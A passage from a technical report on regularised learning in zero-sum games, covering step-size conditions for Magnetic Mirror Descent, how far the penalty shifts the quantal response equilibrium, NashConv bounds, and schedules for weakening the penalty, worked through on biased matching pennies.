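The proof follows the continuous-time derivation with one new term, the error from responding to an outdated opponent. Sokota and colleagues bound this error by the sum of two quantities, KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) and τ²M² KL(πₜ₊₁, π*). The penalty for moving away from the current policy supplies a matching −KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ), which offsets the first. The penalty towards the reference supplies −ητ KL(πₜ₊₁, π*), which is large enough to offset the second when τM² ≤ η. What remains is

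Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ − ητ Dₜ₊₁

The continuous-time bound simply discarded the divergence KL(π, π*). The discrete proof needs it to pay for the overshoot.

At the largest permitted step, ητ equals η²/M², so the number of steps needed grows with (M/η)², and halving η about quadruples the guaranteed number. In the running example M is 10, so η = 1 allows a step of 0.01, and reducing D a hundredfold takes up to 463 steps. Subtracting 4.5 from every payoff leaves the players' incentives unchanged but lowers M to 5.5, which raises the permitted step to 0.033 and cuts the number of steps to 142. Part of the original 463 was therefore due to how the payoffs were written down.

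The theorem extends to games with several moves if the program represents each policy in sequence form, as the products of a player's own move probabilities along each path, and uses a version of entropy suited to that form. Learning then converges to the quantal response equilibrium of the equivalent matrix game at a similar exponential rate. Most programs apply the update separately at each information state, and Sokota and colleagues have no proof that this version converges. They tested it with τ = η/10 on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small Dark Hex board and Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and it converged on all four.

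### How large a step is too large

The condition τ ≤ η/M² is sufficient but far from necessary. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same update under the name KLENT and give a weaker condition. They write α for the weight on the policy's entropy and β for the weight on the KL divergence from the current policy. In the notation used here α is η with a uniform reference, and β is 1/τ. The update converges to its fixed point from nearby policies if

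α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖² / 4

where R is the payoff matrix and ‖R‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector.

For biased matching pennies, ‖R‖ is 10.11, so the right-hand side is 25.55. With α = 1, β must exceed 12.3, so the step size can be at most 0.081. Without the pull towards the current policy (β = 0), α would have to exceed 5.05.

The proof of the earlier theorem, by Sokota and colleagues, needs only αβ ≥ M², where M is the largest payoff. Ota and colleagues write this condition as αβ > ‖R‖², which would make their own condition always easier to satisfy, but M can be much smaller than ‖R‖ when there are many actions. When each player has two actions, ‖R‖ is at most 2M, and the new condition is always weaker. In larger games, either condition can be weaker. The earlier theorem also holds from any interior starting point, while the new one covers only a neighbourhood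 of the equilibrium.

Ota and colleagues derive their condition from a sharper one that depends on the equilibrium itself. For two actions it takes only a few lines. Near the equilibrium, a small change in v, the column player's log-odds, changes y by y*(1 − y*) times as much, and the same holds for u and x. Substituting this into the update rules gives a rotation combined with a change of scale. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

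√(β² + ω²) / (α + β), where ω = 13 √( x*(1 − x*) y*(1 − y*) )

This factor is below 1 exactly when α(α + 2β) > ω². If the factor is above 1, the equilibrium repels nearby policies. At α = 1, ω² is 3.26, about an eighth of the 25.55 in the general condition.

The largest step sizes in the running example, with a uniform reference, are:

| Condition | Starting point | η = 1 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
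| Sokota and colleagues | any interior policies | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Ota and colleagues, general | near equilibrium | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| Ota and colleagues, at the equilibrium | near equilibrium | 0.88 | 0.14 |

Near the equilibrium, the best step size for η = 1 is about 0.31. It reduces D a hundredfold in about 17 steps, compared with the 463 steps that the first theorem guarantees at the largest step size it allows. In every row, a weaker penalty requires a smaller step size.

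Ota and colleagues tested their condition on ordinary matching pennies and found the boundary between convergence and cycling where the condition predicts. This game is a favourable test because its equilibrium is uniform, which makes the general condition coincide with the exact one. When the equilibrium is far from uniform, the general condition can rule out many settings under which learning converges.

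### The scale of the payoffs

A KL divergence has no units, but payoffs do, so η is measured in units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies ‖R‖ by 100, and α and β must both be multiplied by 100 for learning to behave as before.

If the payoffs in the running example are in dollars, the settings α = 1 and β = 2 give α(α + 2β) = 5, which exceeds 3.26, so learning converges. If a programmer restates the payoffs in cents and keeps the same settings, the effect is the same as using α = 0.01 and β = 0.02 in dollars. Then α(α + 2β) is 0.0005, while ω² is still about 2.9, so the players cycle.

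A value of η from one game is therefore of little use in another until the payoffs are on the same scale, and even then the structure of the game matters. In their board-game experiments, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Ota and colleagues used α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, so α(α + 2β) was 0.0069. Matching pennies with the same payoffs requires a value above 1.

Those board games, including Go and Othello, are turn-based and both players see the whole position, so a player never needs to randomise. For games of this kind with bounded length, Ota and colleagues prove convergence by working backwards from the end. The values of final positions are fixed, so the action values one move earlier are fixed too. At each update, the gap between the policy's log-probabilities there and their limit is multiplied by β/(α + β), for any positive α. Once those log-probabilities have settled, the action values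 at the position before are nearly fixed, and the same argument applies at each earlier position back to the start.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers smoothed players' responses to make learning converge before they used the reward penalty. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved convergence in zero-sum games when players track how often the opponent has chosen each action and play a perturbed best response, which varies smoothly with payoffs. Leslie and Collins (2005) proved the same for a form of Q-learning in which players see only their own payoffs, keep a running estimate of each action's value, and choose actions by a softmax over the estimates.

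With a uniform reference, the log-ratio penalty makes the score u discount past payoffs exponentially. Under du/dt = 13y − 11 − ηu, a payoff difference from t units of time ago counts for only exp(−ηt) of its original size. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe related work on players who discount past payoffs in this way. Plain Follow the Regularised Leader is the limit η → 0, where past payoffs keep their full weight.

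Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, borrowed a different stabiliser from biology. In their method a small share of each policy constantly mutates towards the reference:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [ Q(a) − V ] + η( μ(a) − π(a) )

Mutation is equivalent to adding η(μ(a)/π(a) − 1) to the reward for action a. Up to a constant, this term is the derivative of −η KL(μ, π), so mutation penalises KL(μ, π) instead of KL(π, μ). As π(a) approaches 0, the bonus for action a therefore grows like 1/π(a) instead of −log π(a).

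The payoff terms cancel as before, and Abe and colleagues prove exponential convergence in continuous time. The same derivation gives a rate of at least η times the smallest value of μ(a)/π*(a), so the guaranteed speed depends on the reference, unlike with the log-ratio penalty. The fixed point again differs from the original equilibrium, but its NashConv is at most 2η.

### Sampled payoffs and neural networks

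The theorems above assume full feedback, meaning that each player knows the exact expected payoff of every action. A program that learns by playing sees only one outcome at a time. It can still estimate every action's payoff correctly on average by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of the action it chose and counting zero for the others. The estimate is noisy when probabilities are small. For example, an action with probability 0.01 is chosen one time in a hundred, and its estimate is then 100 times the payoff received.

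Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe the continuous-time equations as the average motion of such a sampled process. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the scores stay bounded, the sampled policies follow the continuous path more and more closely. In the penalised matrix game every path leads to the same point, so the sampled policies converge to it, whereas without the penalty they would follow a cycle.

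With a constant step, the policies instead hover around the shifted equilibrium. The penalty still stops random payoff shocks from spreading the log-odds without limit, as they do in the original game, because the pull −ηu grows with the log-odds while the payoff differences remain bounded. If shocks of variance σ² per unit of time were the only other influence, the variance of the log-odds would settle at σ²/(2η).

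The evidence for the specific algorithms is more limited. The linear rate that Sokota and colleagues prove holds only with full feedback. They note that a related method, piKL, has a guarantee with random payoffs, but for the average policy and at a slower rate. Abe and colleagues show convergence with sampled payoffs only in simulation, where their method did so but the plain and optimistic versions of Follow the Regularised Leader did not.

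Averaging does not remove systematic errors. Suppose a learner's action values are always wrong by up to ε. In the matrix-game derivation, this adds at most εdᵢ to dD/dt for each player, where dᵢ = Σₐ |πᵢ(a) − πᵢ*(a)|. The penalty lowers dD/dt by at least ηdᵢ² for each player, so D keeps falling as long as √(d₁² + d₂²) exceeds √2 ε/η. With η = 0.2 and values accurate to within 0.01, that threshold is about 0.07. Halving η doubles the threshold, so a weaker penalty makes learning more sensitive to errors in the values.

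No comparable result covers neural networks in large games. The proofs assume that the policy at each information state can change independently, but a network uses the same weights at every state, so an update at one state alters the policy at others. The action values are also estimated by a network, with errors that are of unknown size and change as the policies do. Sokota and colleagues point out that, even with exact values stored in a table, neither their own theorem nor that of Perolat and colleagues proves linear convergence in discrete time for updates based on ordinary action values in games with several moves.

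In practice the penalty often works anyway, but Perolat and colleagues report that their neural-network learner could diverge on Leduc poker when η was low. Value errors could explain this, as could a step size too large for such a weak penalty.

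## How far the equilibrium moves

A stronger penalty makes learning more stable, but it also moves the equilibrium further. The new equilibrium is the pair of policies in which each player's policy maximises that player's penalised value against the other's.

### The fixed-point equation

In a matrix game, this condition makes Q(a) − η log(π*(a)/μ(a)) the same number for every action, where Q(a) is the original payoff of action a against the opponent's policy. Solving for π*(a) gives

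π*(a) = μ(a) exp(Q(a)/η) / Σ_b μ(b) exp(Q(b)/η)

The opponent's policy satisfies the same equation, with the opponent's own payoffs and reference policy. Each player's Q depends on the other's policy, so the two equations must hold simultaneously.

Dividing the equation for one action by the equation for another gives the odds between them. If the first action's payoff is higher by η, its odds against the second are e (about 2.7) times the odds under the reference. If its payoff is higher by 3η, they are about 20 times the reference odds.

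The original Nash equilibrium π⁰, the case η = 0, almost never satisfies this equation. All the actions a player uses at π⁰ have the same payoff, so the exponential factors cancel and the equation would require π⁰ to be proportional to μ on those actions. π⁰ also fails if it leaves any action unused, because the shifted equilibrium uses every action. Both policies therefore have to move until each creates payoff differences for the other that balance the penalty's pull toward μ.

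In a game with several moves, the same equation holds at each information state if Q includes later penalties, so the policy is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η). The reach-weighted penalty replaces η with η/ρ₋ᵢ(s), which makes the policy proportional to μ(a|s) exp(ρ₋ᵢ(s)Q(s,a)/η).

The reach-weighted penalty converges faster than the plain one, but its equilibrium can lie much further from the original, especially at rare states. For example, with two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, a uniform reference and η = 0.1, the worse action has probability 0.00005 under the plain penalty. Under the reach-weighted penalty, its probability is 0.30 at a state with ρ₋ᵢ(s) = 1/12.

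### Quantal response equilibrium

With a uniform reference, μ cancels and each policy is proportional to exp(Q(a)/η). *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proposed this equilibrium as a model of people who make mistakes, long before it was used to stabilise learning. In their model, players choose better actions more often, but not always, and expect the same of everyone else. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point at which the players' expectations match what the others actually do. The exponential formula is the "logit" version, and economists' precision parameter λ is 1/η.

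In the logit version, a player chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/η). The same probabilities arise if the player sees each action's payoff with an independent random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) of scale η, and picks the action that looks best. A learner with a penalty of η = 1 therefore ends up playing like someone who misjudges each payoff by a typical error of about 1.3.

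This model often fits human behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss a version of matching pennies in which the row player earns 10 for matching on heads, 2 for matching on tails and 1 otherwise. The column player earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. At the Nash equilibrium the row player chooses heads half the time, whatever the size of its own prize, because its mix must keep the column player indifferent. In laboratory experiments, row players chose heads more than half the time. The QRE also has the row player choosing heads more than half the time, because a noisy player responds to its own payoffs.

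For games with several moves, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) introduced the agent QRE, which appeared earlier as a fixed point of Magnetic Mirror Descent. The standard illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes at once. Goeree and colleagues report that in a four-stage experiment only 7% of first movers did so, and that the take rate rose to 75% by the last stage. Take rates also rise from stage to stage in an agent QRE. A player who expects others to pass by mistake has good reason to pass early.

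*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* notes that two games can differ only in strategically irrelevant details and still have different agent QREs. For example, splitting one choice among three actions into two successive choices keeps the Nash outcomes the same but changes the probabilities that uniform play gives the three actions. Likewise, in a penalised game with a uniform reference, encoding a move as two steps, such as picking a piece and then a destination, gives a different shifted equilibrium from listing all the moves together.

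### The running example

In biased matching pennies with a uniform reference, the fixed-point equations for x and y, the row and column players' probabilities of action 1, are

log( x/(1 − x) ) = (13y − 11)/η

log( y/(1 − y) ) = (11 − 13x)/η

Rearranging them gives the exact size of each shift from the original 11/13:

y − 11/13 = (η/13) log( x/(1 − x) )

11/13 − x = (η/13) log( y/(1 − y) )

Each player's shift depends on the other player's log-odds. The row player incurs a higher penalty on its likelier action, so action 1 must have a higher payoff than action 2 to keep its probability above one half. Only the column player can create that difference, by choosing action 1 more often. Likewise, the row player's policy has to shift until it offsets the column player's penalty.

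These equations can be solved for any η by rearranging one and substituting it into the other, which leaves one equation in x with a single root that bisection can find. Inserting a guess for y into the first equation, inserting the resulting x into the second, and repeating is less reliable. This works at η = 10 but cycles at η = 1 and below, for the same reason that learning without a pull towards the current policy cycles under a weak penalty.

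The table shows the solutions. The rows for η = 0.5, 1 and 10 use the settings for which Perolat and colleagues plotted learning paths. NashConv is calculated for the original game.

| η | Row plays 1 | Column plays 1 | NashConv | η × summed entropies | 2η log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.052 | 0.086 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.869 | 0.104 | 0.173 | 0.277 |
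| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.892 | 0.253 | 0.444 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.455 | 0.950 | 1.386 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.19 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The penalty pulls both players towards one half, yet at moderate η the column player moves away from it. The row player shifts towards action 2, which makes the payoff of 10 more likely, and the column player guards against this by choosing action 1 more often. This response outweighs the column player's own penalty until η reaches 4.5/log 5.5, or about 2.64. At that point the row player chooses uniformly and the column player is back at 11/13. At higher η the column player also moves towards one half, while the row player goes past one half and favours action 2, which is the better choice against an opponent who plays almost at random.

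One player can thus end up further from its reference than it was at the original equilibrium. The two together cannot. At the shifted equilibrium neither player gains in the penalised game by switching back to its original policy. Adding these two conditions gives

η [ KL(π*, μ) − KL(π⁰, μ) ] ≤ V₁(π₁*, π₂⁰) − V₁(π₁⁰, π₂*)

where each divergence is summed over both players. The right-hand side is never positive, because π₂⁰ holds the row player to the value of the game at most and π₁⁰ guarantees the row player at least that value. The summed divergence from the reference therefore never rises. At η = 1 the column player's entropy falls from 0.429 to 0.320 and the row player's rises from 0.429 to 0.631, so the total goes up.

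The inequality also applies when the original game has several equilibria. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) notes that even a zero-sum game can have more than one Nash equilibrium, but its QRE is unique for any positive η. With a uniform reference, that QRE has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium.

The shift at η = 1 changes payoffs substantially. The row player's guaranteed average payoff falls from 0.692 to 0.350, and the column player's worst-case average loss rises from 0.692 to 0.805. The row player accounts for about three quarters of the NashConv of 0.455 because its strategy moved further.

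### How large the loss can be

The fixed-point equation also gives the NashConv of the shifted equilibrium in closed form. With a uniform reference, Q(a) = η log π*(a) + k for every action, where k is a constant. Averaging over the player's own policy gives V = −ηH(π*) + k, where H is entropy. The action with the highest payoff is also the one with the highest probability, so the player could gain

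maxₐ Q(a) − V = η [ H(π*) + log maxₐ π*(a) ]

by always playing it. Adding the two players' gains gives NashConv. At η = 1 in the running example, the two entropies sum to 0.950 and the logarithms of the largest probabilities are −0.393 and −0.103, which gives 0.455, as in the table.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the entropy of a policy over n actions is at most log n. For a game with M actions for one player and N for the other, this proves

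NashConv ≤ η [ H(π₁*) + H(π₂*) ] ≤ η (log M + log N)

For other references, the exact gain is η [maxₐ log(π*(a)/μ(a)) − KL(π*, μ)]. This is at most η log(1/μ(a)) for the best action a, so the bound is weak when the reference gives a good action very low probability.

Related results hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) proves that, in any game, a player at a QRE can gain no more by changing strategy than the largest entropy adjustment to its payoffs there, and that no tighter bound is possible. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses such a bound in a method of searching for equilibria. The method requires every action to have positive probability, and an entropy bonus ensures this while keeping the possible gain from deviating in the original game within a known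 limit.

A training run stops close to the shifted equilibrium, not exactly on it. For any pair of policies, NashConv is at most the total that the players could still gain in the penalised game plus η times their summed entropies. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, use this kind of argument to choose η in advance. To reach a NashConv of ε, they set

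η = ε / ( 4 (log M + log N) )

and train until the remaining gain in the penalised game is at most ε/2.

This rule is cautious. For a NashConv of 0.1 in the running example, it gives η = 0.018, although η = 0.19 would achieve that NashConv at the exact shifted equilibrium. The smaller η lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence, which is proportional to η.

### Why no better general bound exists

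For small η, NashConv in the running example is about 0.52η, well below the bound of 2η log 2 ≈ 1.39η. But Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* that no general bound for M × N games can improve on η(log M + log N) by more than a constant factor. Their proof splits the worst case into two separate problems, one for each player.

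A single player's problem shows where the logarithm comes from. For a policy over n actions, H + log max π is largest when one action has a higher probability than the rest and the others share the remainder equally. Suppose one of a player's 1,000 actions gives a reward 5.42η higher than each of the others. The player is then about 226 times as likely to choose the best action as any other single action. But because there are 999 others, the player chooses the best one only 18% of the time, and the average reward is 4.42η below the best action's.

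With 1,000 actions, the largest possible loss is 4.42η, compared with the bound of 6.91η. The ratio of this loss to the bound slowly approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. If both players face this problem and their actions don't interact, the game has a NashConv of 8.84η.

With two actions, the same calculation gives at most 0.28η per player, or 0.56η for the pair. Biased matching pennies reaches 0.52η for small η, so it is close to the worst possible two-by-two game.

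Continuous actions, such as the angle of a throw, need a separate analysis because log n is then infinite. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the payoffs are smooth and the equilibrium uses only isolated points, NashConv is

η (d₁ + d₂)/2

plus a term of order η², where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions of the players' action spaces. Near a best action the payoff falls off quadratically, so the penalised policy spreads around it in a bell curve. A flatter peak lets the curve spread wider but makes each error cheaper. The two effects cancel, which leaves an average loss of η/2 per dimension.

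The equilibrium shift is harder to bound in long games. With the plain penalty and a uniform reference, the argument for matrix games gives a NashConv of at most η log n times the total number of decisions, where n is the largest number of legal actions and the total is the sum of each player's maximum number of decisions. If each player makes 100 decisions among 20 legal actions and η is 0.2, the bound is about 120. When a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, NashConv cannot exceed 2, so the bound is useless and only measurement can establish how far the equilibrium has moved.

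### Games in which the shift disappears

If the reference equals a fully mixed Nash equilibrium, the equation holds there for every η, so the equilibrium does not move. The best-known example is rock-paper-scissors with equal payoffs, where the only equilibrium and the usual reference are both uniform. The same is true of ordinary matching pennies. In either game, a program can set η to 1,000, effectively ignoring the payoffs, and still finish with a NashConv of zero.

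These games are popular for testing stability because the plain learning rules cycle in them, but they can't be used to test how far the penalty moves the equilibrium. Anyone who sees the penalised learner reach the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors could wrongly conclude that it finds Nash equilibria in general.

The shift appears in rock-paper-scissors once a single payoff changes. If rock beating scissors is worth 5 instead of 1, the unpenalised equilibrium plays rock with probability 1/7, paper with 5/7 and scissors with 1/7. For small η, the NashConv of the shifted equilibrium is about 0.92η.

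Changing the reference has the same effect. In the earlier matching pennies example, where the reference puts probability 0.999 on heads, the players settle at a point where NashConv is about 1.27, out of a maximum of 2. With a uniform reference and the same η, NashConv would be zero.

Games with a deterministic equilibrium can also be misleading, because the loss shrinks exponentially as η falls. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, a player with η = 0.1 chooses the worse one with probability 0.00005. When the equilibrium mixes actions with unequal probabilities, the loss shrinks only in proportion to η. The quantity H + log max π is positive for such an equilibrium and zero for a deterministic or uniform one. A good test game therefore has an equilibrium that mixes actions with clearly unequal probabilities, as the running example does and poker-like games usually do.

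### When the shifted equilibrium is the goal

Some designers choose the reference because they want the policy to stay near it. In that case, they intend the shift and are no longer aiming for the original Nash equilibrium.

Programs that play Diplomacy are an example. In this board game, seven players compete for territory and move simultaneously, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk to each other. With more than two players, an equilibrium policy has no performance guarantee against opponents who follow a different equilibrium, so a program has to fit its play to the habits of the people it plays with. Networks trained to imitate human games learn those habits, but according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), they tend to be weaker than the people they imitate.

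That work adds to each player's utility a KL penalty for deviating from an "anchor" policy learned from human games. The anchor corresponds to the reference μ, and the penalty's coefficient λ corresponds to η. The larger λ is, the closer the program stays to human play and the less it pursues its own score.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested an earlier version of the idea, piKL, which applies the penalty while searching for a move. On each turn the program considered up to 30 actions for each player, chosen as the most likely according to the imitation network that served as its anchor. With λ = 0.1 it predicted human moves in 226 games as accurately as the imitation network, and it scored much higher in 700 games against that network. Even λ = 0.001 made play both stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty. The proofs of uniqueness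 and convergence for two-player zero-sum games do not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players, so the evidence there is experimental.

Language models are a second case. Developers often train them on human comparisons between pairs of responses. These preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so no single score ranks the responses. One solution, Nash learning from human feedback, treats the comparison as a zero-sum game in which two players each write a response to the same prompt, and the payoff measures how strongly people prefer one to the other. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) give this game exactly the log-ratio reward used here. Their reference is a fixed policy, typically the model before this training, and their η is 1/η in this report's notation. They seek the equilibrium of the penalised game, and their measure of error includes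 the penalties.

Zhang and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of comparisons. The estimated payoff of a rare response can be much too high, and training then drives the model towards that response. Earlier methods guard against this by subtracting an explicit allowance for uncertainty from every estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty makes this allowance unnecessary, and that the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with several moves.

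Chen and colleagues attribute the protection to the fixed-point equation. Each policy is the reference multiplied by an exponential factor, so an action that the reference almost rules out stays unlikely even when its payoff is overestimated, provided η is large enough for the size of the error. Suppose an action has probability one in a million under the reference, and the estimate wrongly puts its payoff 1 above every other action's. Its probability rises to about 0.015% at η = 0.2, about 2% at η = 0.1, and 99.8% at η = 0.05.

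## Recovering the equilibrium by weakening the penalty

When the goal is the original Nash equilibrium, the shift is an error, and the most direct way to reduce it is to make η smaller while keeping the reference policy fixed. The NashConv of the shifted equilibrium is at most proportional to η, so it goes to zero as η does. But the penalty also makes learning converge, and a weaker penalty makes convergence slower.

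### The best η for a known horizon

Suppose learning starts at the uniform pair and runs with a constant η for a known time T, the horizon. Part of the final NashConv comes from the shift. It is about aη, where a depends on the game and is 0.52 in biased matching pennies. The rest comes from unfinished learning. The summed divergence D from the shifted equilibrium is at most D(0) exp(−ηT), and the extra NashConv is at most proportional to √D, so

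NashConv ≤ aη + b exp(−ηT/2)

In the running example, changing either player's probability of action 1 by d changes NashConv by at most 11d. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence, then gives a bound of 11√D. Since D(0) is at most 0.528, 11√D(0) is at most 8, so b = 8.

Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best choice,

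η = (2/T) log( bT/2a )

and with it the bound becomes (2a/T)(1 + log(bT/2a)), which falls slightly more slowly than 1/T.

To guarantee a NashConv of 0.01 in the running example, T must be about 1,046 and η about 0.017. The shift then accounts for 0.009 of the error and unfinished learning for 0.001. The split is uneven because the error from unfinished learning shrinks exponentially. For the same reason, choosing η too small is much worse than choosing it too large. With T still at 1,046, doubling η raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.018, while halving it raises the bound to 0.094.

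The bound is conservative, since near the equilibrium D falls at a rate of about 2η instead of η, which would roughly halve the time. Even so, averaging is faster here, because the time-average of the unpenalised policies is guaranteed to reach a NashConv of 0.01 by time 139. A weak penalty is therefore useful mainly when averaging is impractical, as it is with neural networks.

We also rarely know the value of a in advance. The general rule of Cen and colleagues sets η to 0.0018 for this target, which makes the guaranteed time about seven times as long.

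### Why discrete steps cost more

Halving η roughly doubles the time needed to converge in continuous time, but roughly quadruples the number of steps with the simplest discrete updates. In discrete updates, each player responds to an outdated opponent and overshoots. A weaker penalty can offset less of this overshoot, so the step size has to shrink along with η.

For Magnetic Mirror Descent, the theorem of Sokota and colleagues allows a step size of η/M², where M is the largest absolute payoff. If every payoff in the running example is lowered by 4.5, M is 5.5, and reaching a NashConv of 0.01 takes up to 1.8 million steps.

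A better proof would lower this number but could not remove its dependence on 1/η². Near the equilibrium, even the best step size shrinks D by a factor of only about 1 + η²/2.9 per step. At that rate, reaching the same target takes about 170,000 steps.

Continuous-time results can hide how many updates a small η requires. In *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*, Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025) study an equation that, in a matrix game, is the penalised replicator dynamics on a faster clock, where one unit of time covers 1/η units of the time used here. Their convergence rate in zero-sum games therefore does not depend on η, and they conclude that in theory a single run with a tiny η is enough. But changing the clock does not change how many of the simplest updates a program needs to follow the same path.

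### Predicting the opponent's next policy

The overshoot would disappear if each player could respond to the opponent's next policy instead of its current one. Cen and colleagues show that D would then shrink by a factor of 1 − ητ at every step, for any step size τ up to 1/η. No program can do this directly, because each player's next policy depends on the other's.

They approximate it with extragradient methods. In their predictive update, both players first take a trial step from their current policies. Each then computes its payoffs against the opponent's trial policy and uses them to take the real step, starting again from its current policy. This requires two payoff evaluations per update. Their other method, an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, needs only one because it takes the trial step using the payoffs from the previous update's trial policies.

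The largest allowed step size now depends mainly on the payoffs and hardly at all on η. For a NashConv of 0.01 in the running example, with M = 5.5, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | Largest step size | Steps | Payoff evaluations per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Mirror Descent | η/M² ≈ 0.0006 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Predictive update | 1/(η + 2M) ≈ 0.091 | 11,500 | 23,000 |
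| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 1/(4M) ≈ 0.045 | 23,000 | 23,000 |

In general, Cen and colleagues need a number of steps proportional to M divided by the target NashConv, up to logarithmic factors. The number of actions affects this only logarithmically. Their proof does not require the original game to have a unique equilibrium, unlike earlier proofs for the optimistic method without a penalty.

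These guarantees assume that both players use the method. Cen and colleagues prove that a single player using the optimistic version against an arbitrary opponent has regret of order √(T log T) over T rounds. This requires a much stronger penalty, with η of order √(log T/T) instead of log T/T, and a step size that shrinks over time.

### Lowering η during the run

A fixed η limits how far training can reduce the error. With η = 0.017 in the running example, the policies converge to a point whose NashConv is 0.009, and further training cannot improve on it. When the length of the run is not known in advance, the program can instead start with a strong penalty and weaken it during training.

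One way to recover the original equilibrium is to lower η a little at every step, so that the shifted equilibrium moves slowly towards it and the policies follow. How close the policies get depends on the sum of η over the whole run, because near the equilibrium D is multiplied by about exp(−2 × that sum). If η falls as exp(−t), the sum never exceeds 1, so D falls only about sevenfold and the players end up cycling again.

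If η falls as c/t, the sum of η grows without limit. The error from unfinished learning then falls as t^(−c), so for any c above 1 the NashConv in the running example falls in proportion to 1/t. With the simplest discrete updates, the step size has to shrink too, and the sum of η² must grow without limit instead, so η can fall no faster than about 1/√n over n steps.

In optimisation this technique is called iterative Tikhonov regularisation. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag developed it in 2010 for games with noisy payoffs, using a quadratic penalty instead of a KL divergence. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019) uses the same kind of decaying term. Its proof relies on the Tikhonov sequence, which consists of the exact solutions of the penalised problems as the penalty weakens. The proof first shows that the learner stays within a bounded distance of this sequence, and then that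 the limit is a Nash equilibrium. *A Distributed Iterative Tikhonov Method for Networked Monotone Aggregative Hierarchical Stochastic Games* (2023) continues this line of work.

The other way is to hold η constant for a while, then halve it, repeatedly. Each stage takes time proportional to 1/η, up to logarithms, so the last stage takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. Starting from η = 1 in the running example, six halvings bring η to 1/64, where the shifted equilibrium has a NashConv of 0.008. The values of 1/η over the seven stages add up to 127, of which the last stage contributes 64, so not knowing the horizon only about doubles the running time.

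Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, prove that weakening the penalty recovers the equilibrium in games with several moves and hidden information. Their method uses optimistic updates, policies in sequence form and an entropy suited to that form. For a fixed η, it converges exponentially to the shifted equilibrium. When the method halves η in stages, the NashConv of the current policy falls in proportion to 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

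The step size stays the same however small η becomes. With suitably scaled payoffs, it can be 1/(8P), where P is the total number of actions over all information states of both players. Kuhn poker has 12 information states with two actions each, so P is 24 and the step size is about 0.005.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the policies approach the set of Nash equilibria at the same rate. A small NashConv does not guarantee that a policy is close to equilibrium, since in a game with nearly flat payoffs a policy can be far from equilibrium and still lose little. Their proof uses the fact that NashConv is at least some constant times the distance to the nearest equilibrium. In the running example, NashConv is at least twice the summed errors in x and y, so if NashConv is 0.01, those errors sum to at most 0.005. In other games the constant can be much smaller, which makes the bound on the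 distance weaker.

In theory, the program restarts from scratch at each stage. The practical version keeps its current policy and halves η once the players' possible gains from deviating in the penalised game have fallen to a quarter of their value at the start of the stage. Measuring those gains requires an exact best response, which is easy to compute in Kuhn or Leduc poker but impossible in a game the size of Stratego. In experiments on the two poker games, the final policies were much better than those the same updates produced without a penalty.

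Sokota and colleagues tested gradually weakening the penalty on the same four small games they used for a fixed penalty, lowering both η and the step size over time. They compared it with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard averaging method for poker-like games, which runs a separate regret-minimising learner at each information state. Magnetic Mirror Descent did about as well as CFR or better, even though it used its current policy rather than an average. CFR+, an improved variant of CFR, did best.

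None of this carries over to games that are far from zero-sum. Lu and colleagues prove convergence only when η exceeds a constant that measures how far the game is from being monotone. For example, when two drivers choose a side of the road, lowering η below one half brings the instability back.

### When each player sees only its own losses

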